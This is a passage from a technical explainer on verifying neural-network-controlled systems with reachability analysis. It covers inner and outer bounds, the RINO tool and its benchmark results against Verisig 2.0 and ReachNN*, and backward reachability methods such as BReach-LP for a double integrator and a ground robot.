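The smallest slopes give the inner bound and the largest slopes give the outer bound. In the earlier example, x² − x on [2, 3], the slopes lie between 3 and 5 and the half-width is 0.5, so the inner bound is 3.75 ± 1.5 and the outer bound is 3.75 ± 2.5.

The outer bound holds because f changes by at most L between the centre and any other point. For the inner bound with a single variable and l > 0, the slope is continuous and never 0, so it has the same sign everywhere. From the centre, f therefore rises by at least l towards one end of the interval and falls by at least l towards the other. Since f is continuous, it takes every value in between. With several variables, the same argument applies to two opposite corners of the box, which the signs of the slopes determine.

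Rougher enclosures make the inner bound smaller but never wrong. A rougher enclosure of the central value moves a and b apart, and one of a slope lowers lᵢ. A computer can therefore round outwards at every step except the last, where it rounds inwards. If b − a exceeds 2l, the lower end of the inner interval lies above the upper end, and the inner bound is empty.

### Why a strong controller weakens the inner bound

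Suppose that the next state of a plant is x + u and that the controller applies u = −k tanh(x), where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, the next state is

f(x) = x − k tanh(x),

and its slope is 1 − k + k tanh²(x). The slope is smallest at x = 0 and largest at the ends of the interval. The gain k sets the strength of the controller.

| Gain k | Slope | Inner bound | True range | Outer bound |
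|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.79 | ±0.5 | ±0.619 | ±0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.62 | ±0.1 | ±0.315 | ±0.62 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.58 | 0 only | ±0.238 | ±0.58 |

When the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, the true range shrinks by more than half, as it should for a controller meant to steer the state to 0. The inner bound shrinks much faster. At k = 1 the slope at the centre is 0, so the theorem guarantees only the single value f(0) = 0, although the true range is [−0.238, 0.238] and the outer bound is more than twice that wide. The gap between the bounds can therefore be large even when the controller works very well.

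The function equals −0.238 at x = −1 and 0.238 at x = 1, and by the intermediate-value argument it takes every value in between. In this one-variable case, two evaluations give a better inner bound than the theorem does.

Goubault and Putot also refine the theorem by bounding the slope separately on several pieces of the interval. This works because the change in f between the centre and the end of the interval is the integral of the slope. In the example with k = 1, the slope is never negative, and it is at least 0.214 for x between 0.5 and 1. The function rises by at least 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.214 ≈ 0.107 between 0 and 1, so the inner bound grows from a point to ±0.107. Using the greatest slopes on the same pieces tightens the outer bound from ±0.58 to ±0.40. With four pieces, the inner bound is ±0.169 and the outer bound is ±0.314. In a 2022 talk, Goubault and Putot apply this refinement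 to the sigmoid function, on which the basic theorem gives unsatisfactory bounds. RINO offers the refinement as an option.

### Ranges that hold for every disturbance

A real plant also faces disturbances, such as wind, that nobody chooses. The robust range of a function f(w, u) contains every value z that some u can produce whatever the disturbance w:

{ z : for all w there exists u such that f(w, u) = z }.

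The order matters, because u may depend on w. Let l_w and L_w be the sums of least and greatest slopes times half-widths for the disturbances, and l_u and L_u the same sums for the other variables. The theorem becomes

[b − l_u + L_w, a + l_u − L_w] ⊆ robust range ⊆ [a − L_u + l_w, b + L_u − l_w].

Varying u widens the range, and a disturbance narrows it. To be conservative, the inner bound combines the least widening with the greatest narrowing, while the outer bound combines the greatest widening with the least narrowing.

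Take f(w, u) = u² − 2w, with both variables between 2 and 3. At the centre, f = 1.25. The slope in w always has size 2, and the slope in u lies between 4 and 6. Multiplying by the half-width 0.5 gives l_w = L_w = 1, l_u = 2 and L_u = 3. If both variables are free, the inner bound is 1.25 ± 3, the outer bound is 1.25 ± 4, and the true range is [−2, 5]. If w is a disturbance, Goubault and Putot obtain the inner bound [0.25, 2.25] and the outer bound [−0.75, 3.25]. The true robust range is [0, 3], because f cannot go below 0 when w = 2 and cannot go above 3 when w = 3.

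For a dynamical system, f gives the state at some time t, and u can stand for the initial state. A state is then in the robust reachable set if, for every disturbance, some initial state leads to it. If this set intersects the unsafe set, then for every disturbance, some initial state leads to an unsafe state. For example, the car in the 2019 paper by Goubault and Putot passes 0.95 within 4 seconds for some values of its controller's two gains. The robust inner bound also shows that, for every value of one gain, the car gets that far from some starting state with some value of the other gain. When the two gains swap roles, the robust bound no longer reaches 0.95, so it proves nothing about that case.

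Sometimes one has to choose without knowing the disturbance. Let z = x + w, where x is the choice, w is the disturbance, and both lie between −1 and 1. If x can respond to w, choosing x = −w always gives z = 0. If x comes first, no value of z is guaranteed, because w will change the result. The lecture slides by Goubault and Putot, which cite their 2024 and 2026 papers, give a procedure for any such order of choices. It starts from the central value and works backwards from the last choice to the first. Each free variable widens the interval and each disturbance narrows it. If the interval becomes empty, the procedure stops, because no earlier choice can restore it. This happens in the example when x comes first.

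The slides apply the procedure to a vehicle that moves forwards and steers slightly, with a small disturbance to its speed. The starting state and the steering are fixed before the disturbance, but the arrival time, which can be anything up to 0.5, is chosen after it and can compensate for it. The inner bound on the forward position is [−0.095, 0.590] and the outer bound is [−0.100, 0.605], so the two nearly coincide.

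### From the network to the flow of the loop

To analyse B1, RINO applies the theorem to the function that maps an initial state to the value of x₁ or x₂ at time t. This function has no formula, but the theorem needs only an enclosure of the function's value at the centre and bounds on its slopes. RINO computes both by enclosing solutions of differential equations.

RINO represents uncertain quantities as affine forms. An affine form is a central value plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In B1, the initial state is

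x₁ = 0.85 + 0.05ε₁, x₂ = 0.55 + 0.05ε₂.

Quantities that depend on the same unknown share a symbol, which preserves the correlations between them. The states that several affine forms describe together form a zonotope.

Linear operations on affine forms are exact, including the weighted sums in each network layer. A nonlinear operation adds a new unknown to account for the error of a linear approximation. For inputs between −1 and 1, the sigmoid differs from the line 0.5 + 0.231z by at most about 0.0071, so an input of z = ε gives an output of 0.5 + 0.231ε + 0.0071η, where η is the new unknown. This form keeps the output's dependence on the input except in the small η term. RINO builds its own enclosure of the sigmoid from the exponential function and a division, which may be less tight. Nonlinear operations in the plant also add unknowns, so the square of the initial velocity, for example,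 becomes 0.30375 + 0.055ε₂ + 0.00125η.

Within each control period, RINO only has to enclose the solution of the plant's equation with a fixed but uncertain u. It uses a Taylor expansion in time, whose coefficients follow from the equation itself. The second derivative of the velocity, for instance, is

x₂″ = 2ux₂(ux₂² − x₁) − x₂.

RINO finds the rough region that the remainder requires by trying a region and checking that the solution cannot leave it during the step. The main experiments use a step of 0.05, which gives four steps in each control period and 140 in the whole run, but the analysis passes through the network only 35 times. The controller must act only at step boundaries, because the control input can jump when it acts.

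The slopes come from a second set of differential equations. Let p and q be the slopes of x₁ and x₂ with respect to one of the initial values. Differentiating the equations of the plant gives

p′ = q, q′ = −p + 2ux₂q + x₂²g,

where g is the slope of the control input u with respect to the same initial value. The controller computed u from the state at the start of the period, so g combines the slopes of the network with the values of p and q at that moment. RINO differentiates the network with the identity σ′ = σ(1 − σ). At time 0, p and q are 1 and 0 for the initial position, and 0 and 1 for the initial velocity. RINO encloses these equations with Taylor expansions as well.

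At each time, RINO has an enclosure of the trajectory from the central state (0.85, 0.55), an enclosure of all trajectories, and bounds on the four slopes. The theorem uses these to give inner intervals for x₁ and x₂. If the bounds on a slope include 0, the corresponding initial value contributes nothing to the inner bound.

Goubault and Putot note in the slides that the looseness of the inner bound does not build up from step to step, because RINO calculates each inner interval directly from the outer enclosures. An inner bound can therefore be empty at one time and non-empty later. The alternative is to push the inner set forwards. The 2022 talk compares the two approaches on a five-variable discrete-time model of bees choosing a nest site, with no neural network. Pushing the inner set forwards took 1.7 seconds, but the bounds were imprecise and diverged after about 800 steps. Differentiating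 the whole sequence of steps from the start took 57 seconds and gave usable bounds for 1,500 steps. The inner bound still loosens over time, because the outer enclosures of the slopes do.

### Several variables at once

The theorem gives separate inner intervals for x₁ and x₂, and their product may contain pairs that the system never reaches. Robust ranges make it possible to find an inner bound on the reachable pairs.

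Let f₁ and f₂ be functions of x₁ and x₂. Treat x₂ as a disturbance for f₁ and find an interval Z₁ such that, for every z in Z₁ and every x₂, some x₁ gives f₁(x₁, x₂) = z. In the same way, treat x₁ as a disturbance for f₂ and find an interval Z₂. Then the system reaches every pair in the rectangle Z₁ × Z₂.

To see why, fix a pair (z₁, z₂) in the rectangle. For every x₂ there is an x₁ with f₁(x₁, x₂) = z₁, and for every x₁ there is an x₂ with f₂(x₁, x₂) = z₂. These two rules define a map from the input box to itself. If both rules are continuous, which Goldsztejn's results guarantee for functions built from elementary operations, then by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map sends some point to itself. At that point both equations hold, so a single input produces both z₁ and z₂.

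In the 2020 paper, Goubault and Putot take f₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4 and f₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4, with both variables between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope of f₁ in x₁ and of f₂ in x₂ is at least 6.8, while the slope of each function in the other variable is at most 0.4 in magnitude. Taken separately, each function has the inner interval [−0.68, 0.68]. For the pair, the other variable reduces each bound by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the inner bound is the square [−0.64, 0.64]². If x₁ were assigned to f₂ and x₂ to f₁, the inner bound would be empty.

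The inner rectangle can also be empty when the set of states has kept its full area. Without control, the plant of B1 rotates this set in the plane. After a time of π/4, the initial square has turned by 45 degrees, and x₁ and x₂ each depend equally on both initial values. The influence of the variable treated as a disturbance then cancels that of the other, so the inner rectangle shrinks to a point.

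Goubault and Putot solve this problem with skewed boxes. They multiply the functions by the inverse of the matrix of central slopes, find an inner rectangle for the result, and transform it back into a parallelogram. In the rotation example, this turns the square upright and recovers all of it. The 2020 paper includes a nonlinear example in which the ordinary method finds only empty rectangles, but the skewed box gives a sizeable parallelogram.

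Skewed boxes do not help when the reachable set becomes thin. The matrix of slopes is then nearly singular, so multiplying by its inverse turns small errors in the slopes into large ones.

### The refutation

For B1, RINO's outer bound on x₁ passes 1, which alone would leave the safety property undecided. The inner bound also passes 1, which refutes the property.

At time 7, the bounds are as follows.

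| Variable | Outer bound | Inner bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.1016, 0.1533] | [0.1209, 0.1340] |
| x₂ | [0.1719, 0.2004] | empty |

The position is then far below 1, so the violation happens earlier in the run. By time 7 the inner interval for x₁ is only a quarter as wide as the outer one. Goubault and Putot also simulated trajectories from sample initial states, and the range of these trajectories nearly matches the outer bound. Nearly all of the gap is therefore due to the inner bound being too narrow.

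The inner interval for x₁ has a half-width of about 0.0065, and each initial interval has a half-width of 0.05, so by the basic theorem the least slopes in the two initial values add up to at least 0.13. If the true half-width is close to that of the outer bound, about 0.026, the average slopes must add up to roughly 0.52. RINO can then guarantee only about a quarter of the sensitivity that x₁ seems to have. For x₂ it cannot guarantee any. With a time step of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the inner interval for x₁ at time 7 is empty too.

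The bounds on pairs show a similar pattern. The inner skewed boxes are fairly precise during the first steps and rotate to follow the set of reachable states. Later, the samples lie almost on a curve, and an inner bound with any area becomes very difficult to find. The loop has shrunk the initial square, with sides of 0.1, to a set that fits inside a box of about 0.05 by 0.03 and is much thinner than that box. As in the tanh example, but now in two dimensions, states that started apart end up close together, and the sensitivity that an inner bound relies on disappears.

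As it runs, RINO records three ratios, defined in the documentation by Goubault and Putot: sampled width to outer width, inner width to sampled width, and inner width to outer width. For x₁ at time 7, the ratio of inner to outer width is 0.25. An exact inner bound and an outer bound four times too wide would give the same value, so the ratios that involve the samples are needed to determine whether the outer bound is too wide or the inner bound too narrow.

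### What the inner bound adds to a simulated violation

A single simulation could also have refuted the property, because the samples for B1 extend further than the inner bound and some of them exceed 1. A simulation shows which initial state causes the violation, whereas the inner bound only proves that such a state exists. Simulation can also refute properties that the inner bound leaves undecided, for instance when the unsafe values begin just above the end of the inner interval but below the true maximum.

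An ordinary simulation has numerical errors, but running the outer analysis from a single initial state gives a narrow, guaranteed enclosure of one trajectory. If the whole enclosure lies above 1 at some moment, this proves the violation. For a property of one variable without disturbances, such as the limit in B1, this is usually a better test than the inner bound.

The inner bound becomes more useful when the property involves several variables. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a robot can reach every point of a region it has to inspect. Simulations reach only finitely many points, and the intermediate-value argument does not extend to pairs of values. An inner bound on the joint range that contains the region proves that the robot can reach all of it. Goubault and Putot (2019) call this the sweep-avoid problem when the system must also stay clear of unsafe states. A joint inner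 bound that extends beyond a goal region proves that some trajectories miss the goal.

When there are disturbances, a simulation with one particular wind shows that this wind can cause a violation, but not whether the system would be safe in calmer weather. The robust inner bound proves that a violation is possible for every wind in the given range, which no finite number of simulations can prove because each covers only one disturbance. The B1 experiment had no disturbances, however, and Goubault and Putot did not compute robust ranges for any of the network-controlled systems in the 2022 paper, though they describe the extension as straightforward. The 2020 paper gives such ranges for a ten-variable model of a hovering quadrotor without a network, computed by running the system backwards from a target. With a disturbance of up to 0.5 along each axis, the inner bound that holds for every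 disturbance was close to the one that holds for some disturbance.

In 2022, Goubault and Putot wrote that RINO was, as far as they knew, the only tool that computed inner bounds on the reachable sets of systems with neural network controllers. The slides that cite their 2026 paper still use B1 as the neural network example. RINO's method needs smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive, so if the input can take either sign, a bound on the slope must include both values. In 2022, Goubault and Putot were considering extending the method to ReLU networks but expected looser bounds.

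## Adaptive cruise control, TORA and other benchmarks: where the inner bound is tight or empty

B1 is one of nine systems on which Goubault and Putot tested RINO in 2022. They took most of the systems from the test set of a competing tool, Verisig 2.0, and published the inner and outer intervals of every state variable at the end of each run. The ratio of inner to outer width ranges from almost 1, where the two bounds nearly coincide, to 0, often within a single system. Unless stated otherwise, RINO's time step in the figures below is 1 for the mountain car and 0.05 for the other systems.

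### Adaptive cruise control: two cars, one network

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car. Each car's state is its position, speed and acceleration. The lead car's acceleration obeys x₃′ = −4 − 0.0001x₂² − 2x₃, where x₂ is its speed, so it brakes throughout the run. The following car's acceleration obeys the same equation in its own variables, with −4 replaced by 2u, where u is the network's output. Each starting position is uncertain by 1 and each starting speed by 0.05. RINO gives these bounds after 5 time units.

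| Variable | Outer bound | Inner bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car, position | [229.046, 230.295] | [229.046, 230.295] |
| Lead car, speed | [22.8189, 22.8682] | [22.8189, 22.8682] |
| Lead car, acceleration | [−2.02848, −2.02836] | [−2.02848, −2.02836] |
| Following car, position | [159.877, 161.018] | [160.026, 160.869] |
| Following car, speed | [29.8929, 30.0058] | empty |
| Following car, acceleration | [−0.3084, 0.0140] | empty |

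The inner and outer bounds on the lead car agree to every printed digit because its motion is almost linear in its starting state. A car that starts 1 further ahead finishes 1 further ahead, and one that starts 0.05 faster gains about 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Together these give a width of 1.25, close to the 1.249 of RINO's interval. The only nonlinear term is the drag, 0.0001x₂², and its slope barely changes over a speed range of 0.05. The least and greatest slopes in the mean-value bound are therefore almost equal, which leaves almost no gap between the inner and outer bounds. The network does not affect the lead car, because u does not appear in its equations.

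For the following car's position, the inner interval is 74% as wide as the outer one. If u were the same for every starting state, the final positions would spread over about 1.25, as they do for the lead car. The outer interval is only 1.141 wide, which proves that the controller brings the trajectories closer together. Most of the uncertainty still comes directly from the starting position, so the slope of the final position with respect to it is guaranteed to stay well away from zero. The speed and acceleration depend on the starting positions only through the network, whose slopes RINO bounds less tightly, and their inner intervals are empty.

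The outer bounds can verify some properties even when the inner intervals are empty. At time 5, the lead car's position is at least 229.046 and the following car's is at most 161.018, so the cars are at least 68 apart. This is enough to verify any smaller required distance at that time.

### TORA: a spring that the controller hardly touches

TORA stands for translational oscillator with rotational actuator. It is a cart on a spring, and a weight that rotates on board pushes the cart back and forth. The network controls the rotation:

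x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u.

The variables x₁ and x₂ describe the cart, and x₃ and x₄ describe the rotating weight. With a tanh controller, the inner bound after 5 time units is 49% as wide as the outer bound for x₁ and 70% as wide for x₂. It is empty for x₃ and x₄.

Without the term 0.1 sin x₃, the cart would oscillate, and x₁(5) would equal x₁(0) cos 5 + x₂(0) sin 5. Both starting intervals have a half-width of 0.01, so the final intervals for x₁ and x₂ would each be 2 × 0.01 × (0.284 + 0.959) ≈ 0.0249 wide. RINO's outer intervals are 0.0258 and 0.0275 wide, so the coupling adds little to them. It narrows the inner intervals more, because it can raise or lower each slope and the inner bound must hold in the least favourable case.

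The rotation angle x₃ behaves differently. Its spread would grow from 0.03 to 0.03 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.13 if u did not depend on the starting state. The outer interval is 0.029 wide, so feedback removes more than three quarters of that spread. The final angle depends only weakly on where the weight started, and RINO cannot guarantee any of this small dependence. A second TORA controller, built from sigmoid units, shows the same pattern with a weaker inner bound on the cart, 25% for x₁ and 66% for x₂.

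### The mountain car and the small benchmarks

The mountain car is a standard control problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The discrete-time version multiplies the control by only 0.0015. After 75 steps, the inner interval is about half as wide as the outer one for both position and velocity. The trajectories spread out, and the range of positions widens from 0.02 to between 0.095 and 0.188. This spreading helps the inner bound, because a large effect of the starting state is easier to guarantee than a small one.

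The continuous-time version produced no inner bound, although its outer interval for the position was narrower, with a width of 0.135. In a talk that year, Goubault and Putot listed this loss of accuracy as something still to investigate. One difference is that the continuous run has to enclose the solutions of differential equations for the trajectories and their slopes, while the discrete run only applies a formula 75 times.

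B2 has the equations x₁′ = x₂ − x₁³ and x₂′ = u. B3, B4 and B5 are nonlinear systems with two or three variables. In B3, the inner interval for x₁ is 31% as wide as the outer one, and the inner interval for x₂ is empty. In B4, the inner interval for x₂ is 58% as wide as the outer one, and the inner intervals for the other two variables are empty. B1 with a tanh controller has empty inner intervals for both variables.

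In every continuous-time system with both empty and non-empty inner intervals, the interval is empty for the variable whose equation contains u. This variable is the acceleration of the following car in adaptive cruise control, x₄ in TORA, x₂ in B1 and B3, and x₃ in B4. The network acts on it first and most strongly, and its feedback counteracts differences between the starting states. The effect reaches the other variables later and is often weaker. In the discrete-time mountain car, the controlled variable has a non-empty inner interval, but the control is weak.

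For B2, B5 and the continuous mountain car, the tables show ⊥ instead of an inner interval, and the paper doesn't define the symbol. It could mean the empty set, as it commonly does in program analysis. It could also mean that the calculation of the slopes broke down, because the same tables mark empty intervals with ∅ and use both symbols for B1 with the tanh controller (∅ for both variables at a time step of 0.05, ⊥ at 0.01). Under either reading, RINO doesn't identify any values as guaranteed to be reachable in these cases.

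### Smaller time steps

Goubault and Putot repeated the runs, except those for the mountain car, with a time step of 0.01, leaving the plants, controllers and control periods unchanged. The table gives the widths of the final intervals for some of the variables.

| System and variable | Outer, step 0.05 | Outer, step 0.01 | Inner, step 0.05 | Inner, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, following car's position | 1.141 | 1.147 | 0.843 | 0.821 |
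| TORA (tanh), x₁ | 0.0258 | 0.0267 | 0.0126 | 0.0121 |
| TORA (tanh), x₂ | 0.0275 | 0.0285 | 0.0192 | 0.0176 |
| B1 (sigmoid), x₁ | 0.052 | 0.094 | 0.013 | none |
| B1 (sigmoid), x₂ | 0.029 | 0.070 | none | none |
| B1 (tanh), x₁ | 0.122 | 0.238 | none | none |
| B1 (tanh), x₂ | 0.051 | 0.220 | none | none |
| B2 (sigmoid), x₁ | 0.0425 | 0.0451 | none | none |
| B3 (tanh), x₁ | 0.0274 | 0.0256 | 0.0085 | 0.0094 |
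| B4 (tanh), x₂ | 0.0119 | 0.0119 | 0.0068 | 0.0067 |
| B5 (tanh), x₁ | 0.0430 | 0.0433 | none | none |

Goubault and Putot describe the precision as relatively stable, which is fair for most of the systems, whose outer widths change by less than 10%. Only B3 clearly improves. B1 is an exception that they don't discuss. Its outer intervals become roughly two to four times as wide, and the inner interval of the sigmoid version disappears, even though the computation takes 3.1 seconds instead of 0.6. The true reachable set is the same in both runs, so at least 45% of the wider interval for x₁ consists of values that the system never reaches.

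A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each step of length h adds a Taylor remainder of about chᵏ, and that simplifying the set adds an error e whatever the length of the step. A run of length T has T/h steps, so the total error is about

T(chᵏ⁻¹ + e/h).

As h decreases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Suppose T = 7, c = 1, k = 3 and e = 0.0001. With h = 0.05, there are 140 steps and the total is 0.032. With h = 0.01, there are 700 steps, the remainders almost vanish, and the total rises to 0.071. The total is smallest when h is about 0.037. The model leaves out how errors in one step enlarge those in the next, which can make extra steps even more harmful. Goubault and Putot credit the explanation to earlier work by Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff.

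Three years earlier, Goubault and Putot had suggested using higher-order expansions or smaller steps when the gap between the inner and outer bounds grows. In B1 the gap had grown, and smaller steps widened it further.

### The comparison with Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*

The same experiments compared RINO with two tools that compute only outer bounds. Verisig 2.0 encloses the network's behaviour in Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval for the error. ReachNN* is a successor to the method that *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced to handle many kinds of activation function. The method runs the network at a grid of states, fits a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the sampled outputs, and bounds the error using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. For a ReLU unit with inputs x from −1 to 1, sampled at −1, 0 and 1, the polynomial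 is ((x + 1)/2)², which differs from the true output by at most 0.25. Because the polynomial is a function of the state, it keeps part of the correlation between state and control. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Goubault and Putot report that RINO was 13 to 638.5 times as fast as the other tools, even with the time to compute inner bounds included, but the ratios in their table run from 8.9 to 500.8. The difference seems to come from Docker, the software container in which they ran the other tools. On the cruise control benchmark, Verisig 2.0 took 3,829 seconds, while RINO took 7.65 seconds inside Docker and about 6 outside it, giving ratios of about 500 and 638. The table's range is therefore the one that compares the tools under the same conditions.

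Step sizes explain part of the speed difference. For Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*, Goubault and Putot used the settings from Verisig 2.0's published experiments. On cruise control, those settings limit Verisig's steps to 0.001, so it takes at least 5,000 steps where RINO takes 100. With a fixed step of 0.05, Verisig became too imprecise on everything except TORA. At a step of 0.01, RINO is still about 198 times faster on cruise control and 7 times faster on the sigmoid version of B3.

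RINO and Verisig 2.0 were similarly precise on most systems, with interval widths that differed by at most about 2% on B3 and B5. On the sigmoid version of B1, Verisig's intervals were 12% and 41% wider than RINO's when RINO used a step of 0.05, but about 40% narrower when it used 0.01. ReachNN*'s intervals were much looser on several variables, including one in B3 where they were ten times as wide. ReachNN* also ran out of memory on TORA and timed out on cruise control.

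The outer bounds that RINO and Verisig 2.0 give for TORA conflict. Two outer bounds on the same set must overlap, since each contains the whole set. But with the tanh controller, RINO gives [0.307, 0.332] for x₄ and Verisig 2.0 gives [0.492, 0.524], and their intervals for x₃ don't overlap either. With the sigmoid controller, the intervals for x₄ are again far apart. Either the two tools analysed different systems, or at least one of the bounds is wrong. The paper doesn't mention the conflict, and it plots simulated trajectories for B1 to B5 but not for TORA, so the TORA ratios above are less trustworthy than the others.

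These rankings date from 2022, and the tools for outer bounds have changed since. POLAR, which combines Taylor models with Bernstein polynomials to handle ReLU units as well, was new then. Goubault and Putot did not run it, but estimated from published timings that it was slower than RINO. *POLAR-Express* (2023) develops that approach further. The 2026 edition of *CORA Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, describes another toolbox for outer bounds, which covers networks as well as plants and can tune the analysis parameters automatically. Automatic tuning addresses the problem seen in B1, that a user cannot easily guess the best step in advance.

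### What an empty inner bound means

The true reachable set is never empty, because every starting state leads somewhere. An empty inner bound therefore means only that the calculation couldn't prove any state reachable. In the mean-value bound, this happens when b − a exceeds 2l, where [a, b] encloses the central trajectory and l is the least effect that the starting state is guaranteed to have. The enclosure may be too wide, the guaranteed effect too small, or both, and the empty result doesn't show which.

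An inner bound can be empty even when the true range is not, as with the function x² for x between −1 and 1. Its slope passes through 0, so l = 0, and any rounding error at the centre makes the inner bound empty, although the true range is [0, 1]. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, the slope is at least 1 and the value at the centre is 0.5625, which gives the inner bound [0.3125, 0.8125]. The function also reaches these values on the full interval, which contains the piece. RINO lets the user divide the starting range of one variable at a time in this way, according to its documentation by Goubault and Putot.

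An empty inner bound shows neither that the property holds nor that the outer bound is loose. In B5, RINO has no inner bound, yet its outer widths agree with Verisig's to within 1%. This suggests that both are fairly tight, though two tools that rely on similar expansions could share a weakness. RINO also has no inner bound for the following car's acceleration, but there Verisig's interval lies inside RINO's and is a third narrower, so at least a third of RINO's interval is slack if both are sound.

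Even when the inner bound is empty, a guaranteed enclosure of a single trajectory can refute a property. For a single variable, two such enclosures that don't overlap also give an inner bound where the slopes give none, because, by the intermediate value theorem, the system reaches every value between them.

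## A double integrator and a ground robot: backward bounds and exact sets

Nobody knows the true reachable sets of B1 or the cruise control system, so Goubault and Putot could judge RINO's outer bounds only against sampled trajectories and other tools. It is easier to measure how loose a bound is in small discrete-time systems when the analysis runs backwards, from an obstacle to the states that lead into it. As with the preimage of a network alone, a dense sample of simulated states closely approximates the true backward reachable set. When the plant is linear and the controller is a ReLU network, an algorithm can compute this set exactly.

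### Bounding the states that lead into an obstacle

The closed loop cannot simply be run in reverse because ReLU networks are not invertible. Tracing a unit's output of 0 back through the earlier layers can give an unbounded set of states.

*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) avoids the problem by analysing the network only forwards. Its algorithm takes a linear plant, limits on the control input and a target set, such as an obstacle. It first ignores the network and finds a box around all states from which some control within the limits leads into the target. It then relaxes the network over this box to get two linear functions of the state that bound the control input. Finally, it finds the largest and smallest value of each state variable for which some control between the two functions leads into the target. Each search is a linear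 program, and the results form a smaller box.

Suppose that the next state is x + u, that u must lie between −1 and 1, and that the obstacle is the interval from 0 to 0.5. The controller starts to brake at position 1, with u = −0.5 ReLU(x − 1). It does nothing below 1, and states above 1 stay above 1, so the true backward set is [0, 0.5]. If we ignore the network, any state from −1 to 1.5 could enter the obstacle. Over this interval the unit's input runs from −2 to 0.5, and the relaxation gives

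−0.1(x + 1) ≤ u ≤ 0.

The next state therefore lies between 0.9x − 0.1 and x. This interval overlaps the obstacle only if x is between 0 and 0.667, so the outer bound is a third wider than the true set.

Rober and colleagues use "backreachable set" for the states that some allowed control would send into the target, and "backprojection set" for the states that the network itself sends there. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* calls the second set the backward reachable set. These plants have no disturbances, so every state that may enter the target must enter it. The relaxation leaves the control uncertain, which restores the distinction between may and must. An outer bound keeps every state from which some control between the two functions leads into the target, and an inner bound keeps only those from which every such control does. In the example, the inner bound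 is [0.111, 0.5].

### The double integrator

Rober and colleagues first tested the method on a double integrator. In each one-second step, the position changes by the velocity plus half the control input, and the velocity changes by the control input. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of five ReLU units, trained on the decisions of a model predictive controller.

For several steps, BReach-LP takes each box it computes as the target for the step before, so the wrapping effect adds slack at every step. A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, recomputes the boxes. It relaxes the network over the smaller boxes, and each linear program covers all the remaining steps at once. A state is feasible only if it can pass through every later box and end in the original target, with a control inside the relaxed bounds at each step.

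To measure the slack, Rober and colleagues simulated the loop from random states and drew the smallest axis-aligned box around those that reached the target. The error is the extra area of the computed box divided by the area of this sampled box. At the last step, the error was 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, the 88% reduction that the paper reports, so even the tighter box has 3.7 times the area of the sampled one. ReBReach-LP took 3.4 seconds and BReach-LP took 1.3. Because the sampled reference is also a box, the error leaves out the slack that any axis-aligned box has around a slanted set.

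*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) extended this work with a new algorithm, HyBReach-LP, which applies the constraints for all the remaining steps during the first pass. On the same double integrator, its error was 4.68, compared with 24.5 for BReach-LP and 2.97 for ReBReach-LP. With a more efficient way of setting up the linear programs, it took 0.84 seconds, about as long as BReach-LP, while ReBReach-LP took 1.43 seconds.

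Relaxing the network separately over small cells tightens the bounds, but the error stays above 0 even with a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The remaining error arises because the constraints refer only to the boxes, so a state can pass through every box on the way to the target without being in the true backward set.

Sampling also helps decide which cells to split. HyBReach-LP simulates random states and draws a box around those that reach the target. Any outer box must contain this sampled box, so splitting cells inside it cannot tighten the bound. The algorithm therefore splits the cells farthest from it. On the double integrator, this strategy reached the lowest possible error in about 2 seconds, while uniform splitting had not reached it after 5. The gain is much larger in higher dimensions. For a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, the smallest uniform grid that verified safety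 had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells and took 3,796 seconds. Better handling of the linear programs cut this to 1,365 seconds, and guided splitting, with a limit of 750 cells, cut it to 28.

### A robot that can pass on either side

The second test system is a robot that moves on a plane, with its velocity as the control input. The obstacle is a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Rober and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units to imitate a formula that steers the robot around the square.

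If the robot starts in a box of width 1 around (−5, 1), it always passes above the obstacle, and a forward analysis with the earlier tool Reach-LP verifies that it is safe. If the box is centred on (−5, 0), the robot passes above the obstacle from some starting states and below it from others. The forward boxes then expand until they cover the obstacle, and the analysis cannot determine whether the robot is safe.

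Tighter bounds on the network would not fix this as long as the analysis uses a single convex set for each step. When some trajectories are directly above the obstacle and others are directly below it, any convex set that contains them all also contains the straight lines between them, which cross the obstacle. The true reachable set is connected because the network is continuous, so some states must join the upper and lower groups. Under the formula that the network imitates, the robot's forward speed on the centre line falls to 1 + 2 × (−2)/4 = 0 at (−2, 0). The joining states are therefore probably in front of the obstacle, and the set bends around it like a horseshoe.

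The backward analysis of the same controller starts from the obstacle. BReach-LP bounded the states that lead into it over nine steps, and all the boxes stayed close to the obstacle and far from the starting states, which verifies safety for those nine steps. This took 2.35 seconds. The forward analysis took 0.5 seconds but failed to verify safety, only because of the shape of its bounds. Splitting the starting box would help the forward method only if a cut followed the network's decision boundary exactly, which Rober and colleagues consider difficult in practice.

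They also trained a faulty controller, which steers the robot towards the obstacle from states along the line y = −x. The outer bounds on the backward sets overlapped the starting states at the fifth and sixth steps, so ReBReach-LP did not verify safety. This overlap alone doesn't prove a collision, since slack in the bounds could also cause it, but the simulated trajectories reach the obstacle after six seconds.

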